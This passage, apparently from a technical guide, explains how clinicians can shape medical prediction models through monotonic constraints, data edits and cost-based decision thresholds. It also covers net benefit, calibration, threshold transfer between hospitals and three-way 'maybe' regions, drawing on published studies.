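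The clinicians who gave the feedback also co-wrote the paper and worked with the people who had built the method. A team less familiar with the software might overlook a leak or give less useful instructions. The review screen also showed results on the test patients after each round. Adjusting a model in response to its test results breaks a basic rule of fair before-and-after testing, so the later kidney patients provide better evidence than the original ones. According to UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026), three or four rounds took less than eight hours, and tests in real clinical settings were still to come.

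### Requiring risk to rise or fall

In the third round of the brain-injury test, the team restricted the sign of each weight. Models with curves or decision trees need a stronger restriction, because a curve can rise in one place and fall in another. A monotonic constraint requires the score to move in one direction as a feature increases. If the score is the probability of survival and the feature is cancer stage, the constraint is

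score(stage a, other features) ≥ score(stage b, same other features) whenever a < b

In a model made of decision trees, the training algorithm enforces the rule by rejecting any split that would predict better survival for the patients with the higher stage.

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) tested such constraints on data from 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. The model used 23 features to predict whether each man would be alive ten years after treatment. The researchers asked five clinicians how survival should change as each feature increased, with the others held fixed. After discussing the majority answers with a specialist, the researchers required predicted survival to fall as each of nine features increased, including age, other illnesses, several measures of cancer stage and the level of prostate-specific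 antigen (PSA) in the blood.

Without the constraints, the model's average curves for stage, PSA and tumour grade had bumps that made no sense to the clinicians, even after training on 68,345 patients. Adding the constraints removed the bumps and left the AUC at 0.77.

The researchers repeated the comparison with random training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, using 300 sets of each size. The constraints improved the AUC only with 100 or 200 patients. A model trained on so few patients can easily learn accidental patterns, and the clinicians' knowledge ruled some of them out. With more patients, the constrained and unconstrained models performed equally well, but their predictions for individual patients still differed.

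Researchers call this underspecification. Many models fit the data with nearly the same accuracy, and training picks one of them more or less by accident. Experts can therefore choose a model that makes medical sense without losing accuracy, but an unchanged AUC doesn't confirm that their choice is right. When Vallon and colleagues reversed all nine constraints, forcing predicted survival to improve with age and stage, performance fell at every sample size. Measuring performance could therefore detect beliefs that were completely backwards, but it might miss one that was wrong for a small group.

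PSA could be such a case. Some aggressive prostate cancers release little PSA, so among men with high-grade tumours a very low level may be a worse sign than a moderate one. Requiring predicted survival always to fall as PSA rises would remove that pattern along with the meaningless bumps.

The researchers also tested whether clinicians could recognise the constrained model from its predictions. Six clinicians each assessed 36 patients. For each patient, they saw two bar charts, one from each model, and chose the one they thought was better. Each chart showed the five features that had contributed most to that model's prediction. The researchers had trained the models on only 400 patients and selected pairs that differed more than most.

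The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), so overall their choices were indistinguishable from chance. They were more likely to choose it when the patient's two charts differed more (p = 0.031). Vallon and colleagues take this as early evidence that clinicians' preferences could one day guide training. This evidence is weak because each patient had only one assessor and the clinicians were no more confident when they chose the constrained model.

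The format may have made the task almost impossible. A violated constraint shows up when two patients differ in one feature and the sicker one gets the better prediction, but each bar chart showed only one patient. In the survey, the clinicians gave the direction of each effect, which they could judge from experience, and the software could apply the resulting constraints to every patient.

### Corrections by hand and by algorithm

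A team can let clinicians change the training data instead of asking them for rules. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, tested this with 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees who had experience with diabetic patients. The participants worked on a model that predicted type 2 diabetes from eight features, such as blood glucose, age and body mass index.

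Half of the experts edited the data by hand. They could switch features on or off and set upper and lower limits for each one, which removed patients with values outside the limits. The other half could only review and accept automated corrections for problems such as extreme values or a shortage of diabetic patients. Everyone had ten minutes and could retrain the model as often as they liked.

By the end, 84% of those who edited by hand had raised the model's accuracy, compared with 67% of those who used the automated corrections. The groups' final accuracy differed by a statistically significant amount. In the manual group, 71% of individual attempts succeeded, compared with 51% in the automated group. Manual editing took more clicks, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the system or felt they understood it.

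These gains are hard to interpret because the paper's main text doesn't specify which patients the accuracy was measured on. The team's earlier study, *EXMOS* (2024), used a similar system and the same 768 patient records. Participants in that study saw the model's accuracy on the test data and could retrain it repeatedly, then return to the version with the highest score. If the 2025 study worked the same way, participants were choosing edits partly because they happened to suit the test patients.

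Luck alone could produce a high success rate under those conditions. If a useless edit has an even chance of raising test accuracy, someone who tries three has an 88% chance (1 − 0.5³) of seeing at least one improvement. The groups retrained the model about equally often, so this doesn't fully explain the difference between them. But manual editing offers many more combinations to try, and so more ways to find a lucky one. If the limits also removed patients from the test data, accuracy could rise simply because the difficult patients were excluded. Testing the model on a third set of patients, whom nobody had seen during editing, would show how much of the gain was real.

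In *EXMOS*, 70 health workers each used one of three displays. Of the 18 who saw explanations of both the data and the model, 16 (89%) improved the model's accuracy. The success rates for the two groups who saw only one kind of explanation were 40% and 59%. Several participants said they couldn't act on a list of the model's most important features but could see what to fix from a picture of the data. The records contain many zeros for measurements that can't be zero in a living patient, and one participant who saw them suspected a fault in the system, not in the patients.

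*An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (2024) reports that the team's three studies included 174 health workers. All three used the diabetes records, which come only from women, so the results provide little evidence about scans or written notes. Removing patients also has a drawback that accuracy doesn't reflect. A nurse who sets an upper limit on body mass index to remove extreme values may produce a tidier model that has never learned from very obese patients.

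Some of the manual edits made the model worse, and several participants were uneasy about changing medical data on their own. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend that a group of experts approve each change and that the software keep earlier versions so the team can undo mistakes.

### When the surprising curve is right

A clinician who sees an odd curve has to decide whether the model or the medical expectation is wrong. The same shape can have several causes, and some require no edit.

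| Cause | Typical sign | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Too few patients | The shape changes when the team retrains on another random sample | Smooth the curve or add a constraint |
| Faulty records | Impossible values, or many patients with exactly the same value | Correct the values or mark them as missing |
| Leakage | Staff record the feature only after the diagnosis | Remove it |
| Different kinds of patient | The shape appears at only one hospital | Reweight the hospitals or add a feature |
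| Treatment | Risk drops at a value where doctors begin treatment | Depends on the use of the model |
| A real effect | The shape persists across hospitals and treatments | Leave it |

Treatment causes the hardest cases, because the curve then accurately reflects what happened to patients. Suppose doctors give a drug that halves the risk of death to everyone whose blood value is 5.0 or higher. Without the drug, the risk would be 12% at a value of 4.9 and 12.2% at 5.0, but the records show 6.1% at 5.0. A model trained on these records shows a sharp drop in risk at 5.0, so patients with worse blood values seem safer.

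If the hospital wants to predict how many patients will die under its present treatment policy, the model should keep the cliff. If it wants to decide who needs the drug, the model should show the risk without treatment, and the doctor should extend the left-hand part of the curve upwards past 5.0. Smoothing across the cliff would be wrong for both purposes, because it would give patients on both sides a risk of about 9%, which is too low for the untreated patients at 4.9 and too high for the treated ones at 5.0.

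The cliff may also be useful, because patients just below 5.0 have nearly the same untreated risk as those just above it and might benefit from the drug too. *Death by Round Numbers* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) reports patterns of this kind in several hospital datasets. In one, patients with moderately raised creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, had a higher risk of death than patients with severely raised creatinine. The paper attributes this to more aggressive treatment of the severe cases. A doctor who corrected the curve to rise steadily would have removed the evidence that the moderate cases may need more care.

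Test data can't settle these questions if the patients in them were treated under the same policy. In the example, a corrected model predicts a risk of 12.2% at 5.0, but only 6.1% of the test patients with that value die. The edit makes the model look less accurate even though it is right for deciding whom to treat. If all patients above 5.0 received the drug, the records also don't show what would have happened to them without it. The doctor assumes that the curve continues as it began. Evidence for that assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as a clinical trial or a hospital that starts treatment at a different value.

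A weight's unexpected sign can also have a statistical explanation. Each weight in a logistic regression describes the effect of one feature while the others stay the same. In HACHI's second brain-injury model, the positive weight for a normal coma score therefore described a difference among children who had the same answers to the other four questions, including whether they had lost consciousness. Doctors may have been more likely to record a normal score for a child they were worried about. If so, the weight was useful for prediction at that hospital but could fail at one where doctors record the score for every child. Removing it was reasonable because doing so did not reduce accuracy, but rejecting every unexpected sign would also mean rejecting new medical findings.

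Experts can guard against explaining a curve after the fact by stating what they expect before they see it, as the five clinicians did in the prostate cancer survey. If the curve differs from what they expected, the team can check how many patients lie in the region where it differs, read some of their records and find out what treatment they received. If the team still can't find the cause, it can leave the curve as it is and widen the maybe region to cover those patients until it has better evidence.

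## Setting the threshold from the costs of each error

After a team has improved the labels, the features and the form of the model as much as it can, someone still has to decide how high a score must be before the classifier flags a patient. The data alone can't determine this threshold, because it depends on how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to send a healthy one for tests. Clinicians can judge that better than the people who build the model.

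### The cost formula

Suppose that a patient's probability of disease is p. Leaving the patient unflagged has an expected harm of p × C(miss), and flagging the patient has an expected harm of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Flagging is the better choice when

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

Solving for p gives the threshold:

threshold = C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

Only the ratio of the costs matters, so nobody has to express them in money or years of life. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. C(miss) includes only the harm that flagging would have prevented, so it can be low even for a deadly disease if doctors have no treatment for it.

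Heparin-induced thrombocytopenia is a dangerous reaction to the blood thinner heparin. *A machine-learning model for reducing misdiagnosis in heparin-induced thrombocytopenia* treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 0.20 if the model's scores are calibrated.

A team can also try many thresholds on real data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, did this for several cost ratios. When a miss was weighted 1, 2 or 5 times as heavily as a false alarm, the best thresholds were 0.48, 0.34 and 0.14, close to the 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 that the formula gives. At a ratio of 10, the formula gives 0.09, but the best threshold was 0.02. The model already found 99.8% of cases at 0.14, so lowering the threshold to 0.02 only helped catch the last few. A threshold that depends on so few patients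 could easily differ in another sample.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit combines the two kinds of error into one number. If t is the threshold that the cost formula gives, then

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

The factor t / (1 − t) is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. When t is 0.10, it equals 1/9. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* uses net benefit to set thresholds for mammography software and traces the formula to Peirce in 1884.

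In the example with 1,000 patients, a cut at 0.10 finds 81 diseased patients with 169 false alarms:

(81 − 169/9) / 1,000 = 0.062

This is as good as finding 62 diseased patients with no false alarms. A threshold of 0.05 gives 0.058, and a threshold of 0.30 gives 0.049. Flagging nobody always gives 0.

The best cut changes with the cost ratio:

| A miss is as bad as | t | Cut at 0.05 | Cut at 0.10 | Cut at 0.30 | Flag everyone |
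|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 false alarms | 0.05 | 0.076 | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| 9 false alarms | 0.10 | 0.058 | 0.062 | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| 2.3 false alarms | 0.30 | −0.040 | 0.009 | 0.034 | −0.286 |

A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against t, using t as the model's cutoff at each point, and adds lines for flagging everyone and flagging nobody. The model is useful only at cost ratios where its curve is above both lines. The AUC can't show this because it doesn't include the costs of errors.

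### Thresholds that hide a cost ratio

Every threshold implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if nobody chose that ratio. The usual default of 0.5 implies that they are equally bad. In *Deployment-Aware 30-Day Readmission Prediction in Resource-Limited Hospitals*, Malalha, Burhanuddin and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network that predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. At 0.5, it missed 510 of the 675 patients who returned. At 0.12, which implies that a miss is about seven times as bad as a false alarm, it missed 90.

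Another common choice is the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. In the main example, finding one more diseased patient raises sensitivity by 1/100, while one more false alarm lowers specificity by 1/900. Maximising the index therefore means accepting up to nine false alarms for each extra case, because there are nine healthy patients for each diseased one. This ratio happens to match the clinicians'. For a calibrated model, the resulting threshold is roughly the prevalence. If only 1% of patients were diseased, maximising the index would mean counting a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, whatever the disease or the test.

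A minimum sensitivity also implies a ratio between the costs of the two errors. *Non-invasive opportunistic screening for diabetes mellitus* required its models to find at least 90% of people with diabetes. The best model found 93% but correctly cleared only 11% of people without it. About 41% of the people it flagged had diabetes, compared with about 40% of everyone tested, so flagging the whole group would have worked almost as well.

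In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) argue that a threshold should reflect the consequences of the decision, and that no single value suits every clinical setting. They add that a doctor discussing options with a patient may not need a threshold, because the estimated risk is more informative.

### Asking clinicians for the ratio

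One way to find the ratio is to ask each clinician how many healthy patients they would test to find one sick patient. An answer of N gives a threshold of 1 / (N + 1). A team can also describe patients with known risks and find the risk at which the clinician would start to act. In *Update of a prediction model for postoperative shoulder stiffness*, four experienced surgeons chose thresholds of 10%, 15% and 25% in advance. These thresholds imply that failing to give extra physiotherapy to a patient who needs it is three to nine times as bad as giving it needlessly.

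Clinicians' answers may not match what they do. In *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 214 hospital doctors about blood clots that develop in hospital. Guidelines recommend preventive drugs only for high-risk patients but don't define high risk as a probability. The doctors' median answer was 5%, with a range of 1% to 10%. The researchers used the records of 47,889 patients to compare these opinions with other ways of setting the threshold.

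| Method | Threshold | Patients at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients doctors would treat to prevent one clot | 5.4% | Under 4% |
| Clot rate among patients with a high-risk score of 4 on an existing scale | 1.5% | 19% |
| Doctors' actual prescribing | 1.25% | 26% |
| Cost of $100,000 per year of healthy life gained | 1.0% | 30% |
| Youden index | 0.9% | 35% |
| Any gain in health, ignoring money | 0.3% | 100% |

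Two of these figures, 5.4% and 1.25%, may be unreliable. The median doctor would treat 50 patients to prevent one clot. Since the drugs prevent about 46% of clots, this gives a threshold of 1 / (50 × 0.46), or 4.3%, but the paper reports 5.4%. The prescribing threshold of 1.25% is the predicted risk at which half of patients received the drugs. If prescribing rises with risk and only 26% of patients are above that threshold, at most 63% of all patients could have received the drugs. The actual rate was 61%, close to that maximum, so 1.25% is probably a poor summary of the doctors' prescribing.

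The gap between opinion and practice is still large. At a threshold of 5.4%, hospitals would treat only 2% of eligible patients. Moving from a threshold of 0.9% to treating every eligible patient would mean treating 1,035 more patients for each additional clot or major bleed prevented. The researchers want guidelines to state a range of probabilities.

Past decisions can reveal a threshold even where nobody has used a risk score. Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior*, studied 4,705 Stanford patients who had a cholesterol test before 2013. Doctors prescribed statins to 22.2% of them. The researchers calculated each patient's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke and fitted the equation

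probability of a statin = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₁ × ln(risk) + b₂

The probability reached 50% at a risk of 23.0%, where doctors as a group were undecided. It equalled the overall rate of 22.2% at a risk of only 3.6%. Setting the threshold at 23.0% implies that a miss is about three times as bad as needless treatment, while setting it at 3.6% implies that a miss is about 27 times as bad. The researchers acknowledge that only the 23.0% threshold has a basis in decision theory.

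The curve between those points is shallow. It implies that about 36% of patients with a risk of 10% received a statin, so the doctors probably didn't share one threshold. A team that adopts the average also adopts any mistakes or biases in past prescribing. Patel and colleagues therefore suggest using the result as a reference when judging a proposed threshold.

Clinicians can disagree about the ratio because they have different consequences in mind. A mistaken flag does less harm if it leads to a phone call than if it leads to a biopsy, so the team should specify what will happen to a flagged patient before asking for a ratio. Some may include the hospital's expenses while others consider only the patient. They may also disagree about how well early treatment works, which is a question for research and not a difference in values.

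Clinicians often don't need to agree on exactly how many false alarms they would accept to find one more case. In the main example, lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.10 finds 27 more cases and adds 123 false alarms, or 4.6 per extra case. Lowering it again to 0.05 adds 12.6 false alarms per extra case. Among these thresholds, 0.10 is therefore the best for anyone who would accept between 4.6 and 12.6, so a clinician who says 5 and another who says 12 can use the same one.

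### Fitting the threshold to the staff

An alert is useful only if someone can act on it. The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto shows clinicians how many alerts each threshold would produce. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical model that predicts which children are at risk of dying. A threshold of 0.586 gives about 7 alerts a month, about half of them correct, and finds 19% of the cases. A threshold of 0.192 gives about 49 alerts a month, about a third of them correct, and finds 75%. If every alert goes straight to a small palliative care team, the team may be able to handle only 7 a month. If the child's own doctors check the alerts first, 49 may be possible.

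Tables like this usually show the average number of alerts per case found, but the choice between thresholds depends on the number of extra alerts per additional case. At a threshold of 0.10 in the main example, the classifier flags 3.1 patients for each case it finds. In the lowest flagged band, from 0.10 to 0.30, it flags 5.6 patients per case. A clinic that looks only at the average could extend testing to patients for whom the harm exceeds the benefit.

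If the clinic in the example can test only 100 patients, it has to set the threshold at 0.30, which lowers the net benefit from 0.062 to 0.049. This loss is equivalent to missing 13 diseased patients in every 1,000, and managers can weigh it against the cost of more staff. The team should record that capacity determined the threshold. Otherwise, later staff may think that clinicians considered a miss only 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and leave the threshold at 0.30 after the clinic has expanded.

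*Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, which examines alerts for palliative care, also handles the threshold and the value of patients' outcomes separately, setting the threshold from the number of alerts that staff want.

Malalha and colleagues suggest that if a team can make 25 to 30 follow-up calls a week, it should choose a threshold that flags that many discharges. But their reported net benefit of 0.097 at a threshold of 0.12 implies that the model flagged about 37% of patients. If their 30,000 records cover all admissions to the two hospitals over three years, this would be about 70 calls a week across both hospitals. The hospitals might therefore need a higher threshold or more staff.

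### Putting the costs into training

Error costs can also affect the model itself. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest possible gap between the two groups. It calculates a weighted total z, as logistic regression does, and tries to give every diseased patient a total of at least 1 and every healthy patient a total of at most −1. A diseased patient with a total of 0.4 has a shortfall of 0.6. Training minimises

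½(w₁² + w₂² + …) + C₁ × (total shortfall of diseased patients) + C₀ × (total shortfall of healthy patients)

The class weights C₁ and C₀ set how much errors on sick and healthy patients count, respectively. Smaller weights widen the SVM's margin. Setting C₁ to nine times C₀ moves the boundary towards the healthy patients, so the SVM flags more people as sick.

In a model with a straight boundary, such as logistic regression, changing the cut-off shifts the boundary without tilting it, whereas refitting with new class weights can also change its slope. For example, if most of the missed patients are young, the new boundary may tilt to include more young patients while barely changing for older ones. Refitting can therefore change how patients are ranked, for better or worse. It can also weight each patient in the training data separately, so that missing an aggressive tumour counts for more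 than missing a slow-growing one.

Refitting helps less when a model already gives good probabilities. Counting each diseased patient nine times in a logistic regression multiplies the odds of disease by about nine, so a score of 0.10 becomes 0.50. If the model's form fits the true pattern, a cut-off of 0.50 on the new scores flags the same patients as 0.10 on the old ones, and the team has lost calibration for no benefit. If the team also keeps the cut-off at 0.10, it applies the nine-to-one weighting twice and flags everyone with a real risk above about 1.2%. For a calibrated model, moving the cut-off is usually the better first choice because it is quick and easy to reverse.

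A team can also weight the classes without noticing when it balances its training data. *Attention-Driven CNNs as a Strong Default for HER2 Prediction from DCE-MRI* used scans to predict whether tumours were positive for HER2, a protein that some cancer drugs target. About 24% were positive, but the researchers made half of each training batch positive to keep training stable. This has the same effect as counting each positive case about 3.2 times, and raises a score that would have been 0.50 to about 0.76. The best cut-off on separate data was always between 0.65 and 0.75, and the researchers chose 0.70.

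Early programs let people adjust error costs without writing code. In 2010, Kapoor and colleagues introduced ManiMatrix, which displayed a table of correct and incorrect classifications. Users could ask for fewer errors of a given type, and the program adjusted the costs and showed how the other errors changed.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost formula works only if a score of 0.10 means a 10% risk. MedGemma-27B's scores for chest X-rays don't meet this condition. Its threshold for normal X-rays was as low as 0.005 only because its scores were too low. If that threshold were read as a cost ratio, it would mean that failing to recognise a normal X-ray is 199 times as bad as calling an abnormal one normal, which is the reverse of most doctors' priorities.

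The error also varied from one finding to another. For medical devices visible on the X-ray, such as tubes, Wienholt and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.899, which increased specificity from 11% to 82% but lowered sensitivity from 99% to 74%. For fluid around the lungs, they lowered it to 0.072, and sensitivity rose from 70% to 85% while specificity fell from 90% to 79%. They chose all these thresholds with the Youden index, so a hospital would still need to consider its own costs of each error. It could recalibrate the scores and then use the formula, or calculate the net benefit of each threshold on its own patients.

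A change in prevalence can spoil calibration too. Suppose that another clinic uses the classifier from the main example, but only 2% of its patients have the disease. If diseased and healthy patients otherwise look the same as before, then

new odds = old odds × (2/98) / (10/90)

A patient with a score of 0.10 now has a real risk of only 2%. The cost ratio hasn't changed, so patients should still have the test when their real risk is at least 10%. The clinic can correct every score with this formula and keep the threshold at 0.10, or get the same decisions by leaving the scores alone and raising the threshold to 0.38.

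*K-CVD as the Best-Calibrated ASCVD Risk Equation Among Three Country-Specific Equations* reaches a different conclusion, recommending thresholds of 1% to 2%. It tested three formulas for predicting heart and artery disease on 9,532 Chinese adults, of whom 1.2% had an event. All three had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 5% and above, which the paper attributes to the low event rate.

That explanation applies to treating everyone, but a model can select people whose risk is well above average. In the main example, the net benefit is 0.034 at a threshold of 0.30, which is three times the prevalence. A negative net benefit at a 5% threshold means that fewer than 5% of the people flagged had an event, so the formulas overestimated their risk, which recalibration would address directly. Lower thresholds would be justified only if treatment were cheaper or safer than the original thresholds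 imply, and the paper acknowledges that costs, side effects and patients' preferences matter.

Calibration can also fail for one group of patients while looking good overall. If a classifier underestimates women's odds of disease by half, a cut-off of 0.10 flags women only when their real risk is above 18%. Recalibrating women's scores or lowering their cut-off would restore the intended threshold.

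Even when scores are well calibrated, a single threshold will usually find a larger share of cases in groups where the disease is more common. Yan and colleagues check results by sex, age, language and neighbourhood income, and consider separate thresholds for some groups. They note that a model often can't meet every definition of fairness at once, so clinicians have to help decide which matters most.

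### Choosing and testing on the same patients

A threshold usually performs better on the patients a team used to choose it than on new ones. Suppose a team wants to find 90% of diseased patients and has only ten to learn from. It sets the threshold at the second-lowest of their ten scores, which finds nine of them. On average, that threshold will find only 9/11, or 82%, of future diseased patients. With 100 diseased patients, the same method would find 89%.

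As with edits to the model, the remedy is to test on separate patients, but researchers don't always have enough data. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, which looked for signs of tuberculosis in the chest X-rays of people moving to the United States, used separate data to set thresholds where it could. For most of its outside image collections it had none, so it chose the threshold with the highest Youden index on the test images themselves. The sensitivity and specificity for those collections are probably somewhat too high.

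The problem grows with the number of thresholds. In *Development of Machine Learning Classifiers for Blood-based Diagnosis and Prognosis*, Buturović, Mayhew and colleagues (2024) describe a blood test from their company, Inflammatix, for emergency patients with a suspected infection. It measures the activity of 29 genes and gives separate scores for bacterial infection, viral infection and severe illness. Four thresholds divide each score into five bands, from very low to very high.

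The company chose the thresholds with a genetic algorithm. The program generates random sets of four thresholds and rates each set on how informative the top and bottom bands are and how many patients fall into them. It keeps the best fifth, combines and alters sets to make new ones, and repeats. People then adjusted the final product's thresholds by hand to balance measures that the program couldn't balance as well.

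To check for overfitting, the researchers proposed choosing the thresholds in two ways. First, they would choose and test the thresholds on all the patients. Then they would divide the patients into groups, choose thresholds on all but one group, and test them on the group left out, repeating this until each group had been left out once. If the two sets of results differed too little to matter clinically, they would use the full data.

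This protects against chance patterns in the data but not against a change in the patients or equipment. In the training data, which came almost entirely from other laboratory machines, 60% of patients fell in the top or bottom band for bacterial infection. In the validation data from the company's own machine, only 35% did. Falling in the top band was still strong evidence of infection. Patients with a bacterial infection were 7.6 times as likely to be in that band as those without one, compared with 7.1 times in the training data.

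### When a threshold moves to another hospital

Many classifiers use a threshold that was chosen elsewhere. *Performance of federated versus centralized learning for mammography classification* advises against using one threshold for all sites, because a model can rank patients adequately at a new site and still flag too many of them. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* goes further and sets separate thresholds for outpatients and inpatients.

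The cost formula can also help a hospital decide whether to adopt a tool in the first place. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI*, studied a correction to software that searches clinical notes. It improved six versions of the software and harmed seven. Using the correction without local testing is worthwhile only if the chance that it will help exceeds

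harm / (harm + benefit)

In the main analysis this threshold was 0.50, and under different technical settings it ranged from 0.32 to 0.70. It applies to the chance that a tool helps at a given site, not to any patient's score. That chance could not be estimated from published research, because none of the 55 systems Mikkelsen found in the literature had been tested with the correction. A local test with 10 documents had a specificity of 33%, and one with 75 had a specificity of 97%. The numbers come from one kind of software, but they suggest that a very small local trial can be misleading.

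A threshold can fail even after a local check. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* tested a commercial program called Mia on 55,916 past visits to a breast-screening service in north-east Scotland. Mia gives each woman a score from 0 to 1, and the manufacturer had set the threshold for recalling her for more tests at 0.1117. The program ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, but at that threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of them, while the service had recalled 5.0%.

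The manufacturer used some of the local data to calculate a new threshold of 0.2938. The researchers plotted recalls by month and found a sudden jump on each of four X-ray machines, at a different date for each, which matched the date that machine's software was updated. Mia had not changed. With the new threshold, the monthly recall rate was 8% to 13% before the update and 24% to 39% after it. The first human reader's recall rate did not jump.

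The manufacturer then set two thresholds, 0.2712 for images taken before the update and 0.4319 for those taken after. On 45,444 visits not used to set the first local threshold, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women and found 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had detected. The first human reader recalled 5.4% and found 261. Mia would therefore have recalled about 215 more women for each extra cancer it found, so using it alone would be worthwhile only if missing a cancer were more than 200 times as bad as a needless recall. This calculation is somewhat biased towards the human readers because it leaves out 47 cancers that Mia flagged but routine screening had missed. The manufacturer recommends using Mia together with human readers, who could dismiss many of the false alarms.

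Recall rates still differed between machines after the correction. The study covered only one product at one centre, but similar problems have arisen elsewhere. According to MedImaging's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload*, a program tested on 9,266 current cases in London at first recalled more women than planned, and its recall rate remained higher even after an adjustment. An expert quoted in *Expert comments*, from NICE, the body that advises the NHS on new technologies, stressed that performance must not decline when manufacturers update mammography machines.

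Testing only the classifier's own updates would not reveal such a change. *Monitoring AI software updates in mammography* describes a comparison of two versions of another program on the same 600 stored cases. Their AUCs were 0.93 and 0.94, so the new version ranked those images about as well as the old one. Stored images stay the same when a hospital updates its X-ray machines, so the hospital also needs to watch the recall rate for new patients, separately for each machine. Malalha and colleagues recommend recording every threshold with its start date and model version. The Scottish case is a reason to record the scanner's software version as well.

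## Marking out a "maybe" region

A single threshold gives every patient a yes or a no, even one whose score is almost exactly on it. Adding a second threshold creates a maybe region for such patients. The breast cancer test PAM50 already has a region of this kind. It calculates a risk score from the activity of genes in the tumour, and clinics usually divide the score into low, intermediate and high. *The Fuzzy ROC* (Parmigiani, 2019) describes how women in the low and high groups follow set treatment strategies, while doctors consider those in the intermediate group case by case.

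### Three versions of one rule

Engineers call the third answer the reject option. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the version that assigns penalties to errors and to declining. If the penalty is 1 for every error and 0.2 for declining, the system should decline whenever its best answer has less than an 80% chance of being right. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it should decline when the probability of disease is between 20% and 80%.

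In 1980, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described a similar rule for doctors. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* summarises it as three options. Below the testing threshold, the disease is too unlikely to justify a test. Above the treatment threshold, the doctor is confident enough to treat without a test. Between the two thresholds, the doctor investigates further.

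The computer scientist Yiyu Yao arrived at three-way decisions differently, starting from groups of patients whose recorded data are identical. Yao's method accepts the diagnosis if nearly everyone in a group has the disease and rejects it if almost nobody does. Mixed groups form a boundary region, where the decision is postponed. Smits (2026), in *Ternary Decision Trees with Locally-Adaptive Uncertainty Zones*, notes that Yao's thresholds also come from the costs of the possible decisions. The word "reject" can confuse readers because it means declining to answer in Chow's work but answering no in Yao's.

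For a patient whose probability of disease is p, all three approaches compare the same expected costs and choose the lowest:

no: p × C(miss)

yes: (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

maybe: C(review)

### Deriving the region

In the example with 1,000 patients, count a needless work-up as 1 unit and a miss as 9, and suppose that an expert review costs 0.45 units and always gives the right answer. Review is cheaper than a no when

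9p > 0.45, or p > 0.05

and cheaper than a yes when

1 − p > 0.45, or p < 0.55

The maybe region therefore runs from 0.05 to 0.55. It extends much further above the old threshold of 0.10 than below it because a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

| Score | Patients | Cost with one threshold at 0.10 | Cost of reviewing them all | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.05 | 600 | 72 | 270 | No |
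| 0.05 to 0.10 | 150 | 99 | 67.5 | Maybe |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 150 | 123 | 67.5 | Maybe |
| 0.30 to 0.55 | 60 | 35 | 27 | Maybe |
| 0.55 and over | 40 | 11 | 18 | Yes |
| All | 1,000 | 340 | 450 | |

Taking the cheaper option in each band lowers the total cost from 340 units to 245. Experts review 360 patients, so coverage is 64%. Reviewing everyone would cost 450 units, more than reviewing nobody. The 245 units are a best case because real reviewers make mistakes.

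The width of the region depends on the cost of a review. At 0.18 units, it would run from 0.02 to 0.82, and at 0.72 units only from 0.08 to 0.28. At 0.9 units, the two thresholds meet at 0.10. If a review costs more than that, a yes or a no is cheaper for every patient and the region vanishes. In general, the limit is

C(miss) × C(false alarm) / (C(miss) + C(false alarm))

Reviews can also cause harm by delaying treatment. Royer-Carenzi, Lorenzo and Pudlo (2025), in *Reconciling Binary Replicates*, give formulas that let the third answer cost more for diseased patients than for healthy ones. If D is the extra harm that waiting does to a diseased patient, then

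lower threshold = C(review) / (C(miss) − D)

upper threshold = (C(false alarm) − C(review)) / (C(false alarm) + D)

With D at 0.45 units, the region in the example shrinks to scores between 0.053 and 0.38. The lower end barely moves, but patients who score between 0.38 and 0.55 now go straight to the work-up because their risk of illness is too high to wait.

### When the next step is another test

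Pauker and Kassirer's middle option was to use a test that could be wrong. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how to calculate both of their thresholds from the test's accuracy and the single threshold a doctor would use without the test.

Suppose a further test in the example finds 90% of diseased patients, clears 90% of healthy ones and costs nothing. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and a negative result divides them by 9. The clinic acts at a probability of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9. A positive result can raise a patient's odds to that level only if they were at least 1 to 81 before the test, a probability of 1.2%. A negative result can lower them to that level only if they were no higher than 1 to 1, or 50%.

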